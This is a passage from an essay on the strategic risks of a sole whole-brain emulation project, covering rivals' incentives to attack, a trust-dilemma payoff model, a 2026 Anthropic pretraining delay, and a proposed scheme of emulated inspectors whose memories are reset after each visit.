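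If a state seized a company's project, it would take over emulations chosen for their commercial skills, and some might refuse military work. The state would then have to scan and train people it trusted more, which would take months with the scanning methods expected today. The early period after a seizure might therefore be safer than Shulman feared.

### What would rivals do?

Other countries might attack the project before they knew whether its holder would restrain itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would let its owner disable other countries' nuclear forces, those countries would have good reason to attack before anyone finished building it. They could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope to keep the war limited. In one war game about a race to build superintelligence, the countries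 that were behind regularly went to war.

Katzke and Futerman think a leading country could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the technology, if it could mislead them about its progress, or if they thought they had a good chance of winning the race. Rivals' ignorance could more easily protect an emulation project, since few people work on emulation and most governments are probably paying more attention to AI. The project would lose this protection if it needed thousands of microscopes or had just announced its success.

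Good security would not solve the problem, because rivals who could not keep up by stealing the technology might resort to force. Guarding everything at one site would also make the project easier to destroy in a single attack. The Soviet Union, which had excellent spies, copied the American bomb rather than attacking the factories that made it. No rival ended an earlier monopoly by attacking its holder, but those rivals either did not know about the lead or had time to catch up.

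The danger of attack might not make a project more cautious, because leaders who expected sabotage would have a reason to use their advantage before it happened.

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think rivals could agree to hold back. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each country most wants both to show restraint and would race only if it expected the other to race. Each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. To fit their description, a country that races alone should score 2 and the other 0, but their printed table swaps these two scores. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better if p is greater than 1/9.

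That condition is much easier to meet than the two-in-three chance in the simple model of the Baruch Plan, because here a country that races alone gains very little. Katzke and Futerman assume that the winner of a race to superintelligence might lose control of the superintelligence, or lose its own democracy to the people who controlled it. Emulations would be human, so governments might worry less about losing control of them. If a government valued sole success at 11 instead of 2, it would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back.

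### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, voluntarily slowed down. Its CEO announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building an AI model, for its next model. The essay was the sequel to one from September in which he had called for a slowdown in AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

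The delay lasted at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's files against theft and to make the model behave more reliably as intended, and was not responding to an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would have given up half of it.

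The delay probably slowed AI as a whole much less, because Anthropic's competitors could carry on as before. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to coordinate.

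If a sole emulation project paused for six weeks, it would delay the technology by nearly six weeks, since nobody else would be making emulations. The pause would also hurt the project less than it would hurt Anthropic, unless a rival was close behind. But the project's leaders might still not want to stop for long. Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and the leaders could make the same argument about emulations even with a lead of several years.

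### Could the holder share control?

A holder that did not want to dominate others could offer to share control, but the others might not believe it. Bostrom cites the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan offered to share a planned missile defence system with the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not believe the Americans would share their most advanced military research when they would not even share their technology for milking cows.

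Inspection can make a promise more believable, and Shulman suggests that emulations could be unusually trustworthy inspectors. Suppose two countries both have emulations and agree to ban a dangerous kind of research. Each contributes a copy of an official it trusts, and the copies form a joint team. The team runs inside a protective program whose code both countries can read, so neither can secretly tamper with the inspectors.

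When the team visits B's laboratories, both inspectors examine the same camera pictures. Either can raise the alarm without the other's consent, but only in a public message too short to hide a code. After the visit, the computer restores the team to the state it saved beforehand. Country A learns whether B has broken the agreement, but the inspectors keep no memory of the visit that could help A attack.

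This would have met one of the strongest Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan, since no government in 1946 could make inspectors forget where the targets were. Even the scheme's public messages would need strict limits, because 25 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than 33 million places, enough to identify any square kilometre of the Soviet Union.

Whoever controlled the inspectors' hardware would still have power over them. B could feed the team false pictures, or secretly copy it and question the copy of A's official about A's secrets. A program that everyone can read gives no protection if B has altered the machine that runs it. A could send its inspectors in its own sealed computer, but then B wouldn't know what else was inside.

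Shulman's plan also assumes that both countries already have emulations. If a sole project gave its rival the technology to form a joint team, its monopoly would end before the first inspection. The project could instead scan the rival's officials and run them on its own computers, but the rival would have to trust it not to copy and interrogate them. Restoring inspectors to a saved state therefore does not settle who should give up protection first, which neither side could answer in 1946.

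The amount of computing that emulations need might make them easier to bring under international control than atomic bombs. Unlike a few hidden bombs, a hidden emulation file would be of little use while it needed about 20,000 chips in one place, because inspectors could look for large data centres. The holder could also put its computers under joint control a tenth at a time and stop if its rival stopped cooperating. This would work best early on, because once an emulation could run on 100 chips, the holder could hide one in an ordinary office building.
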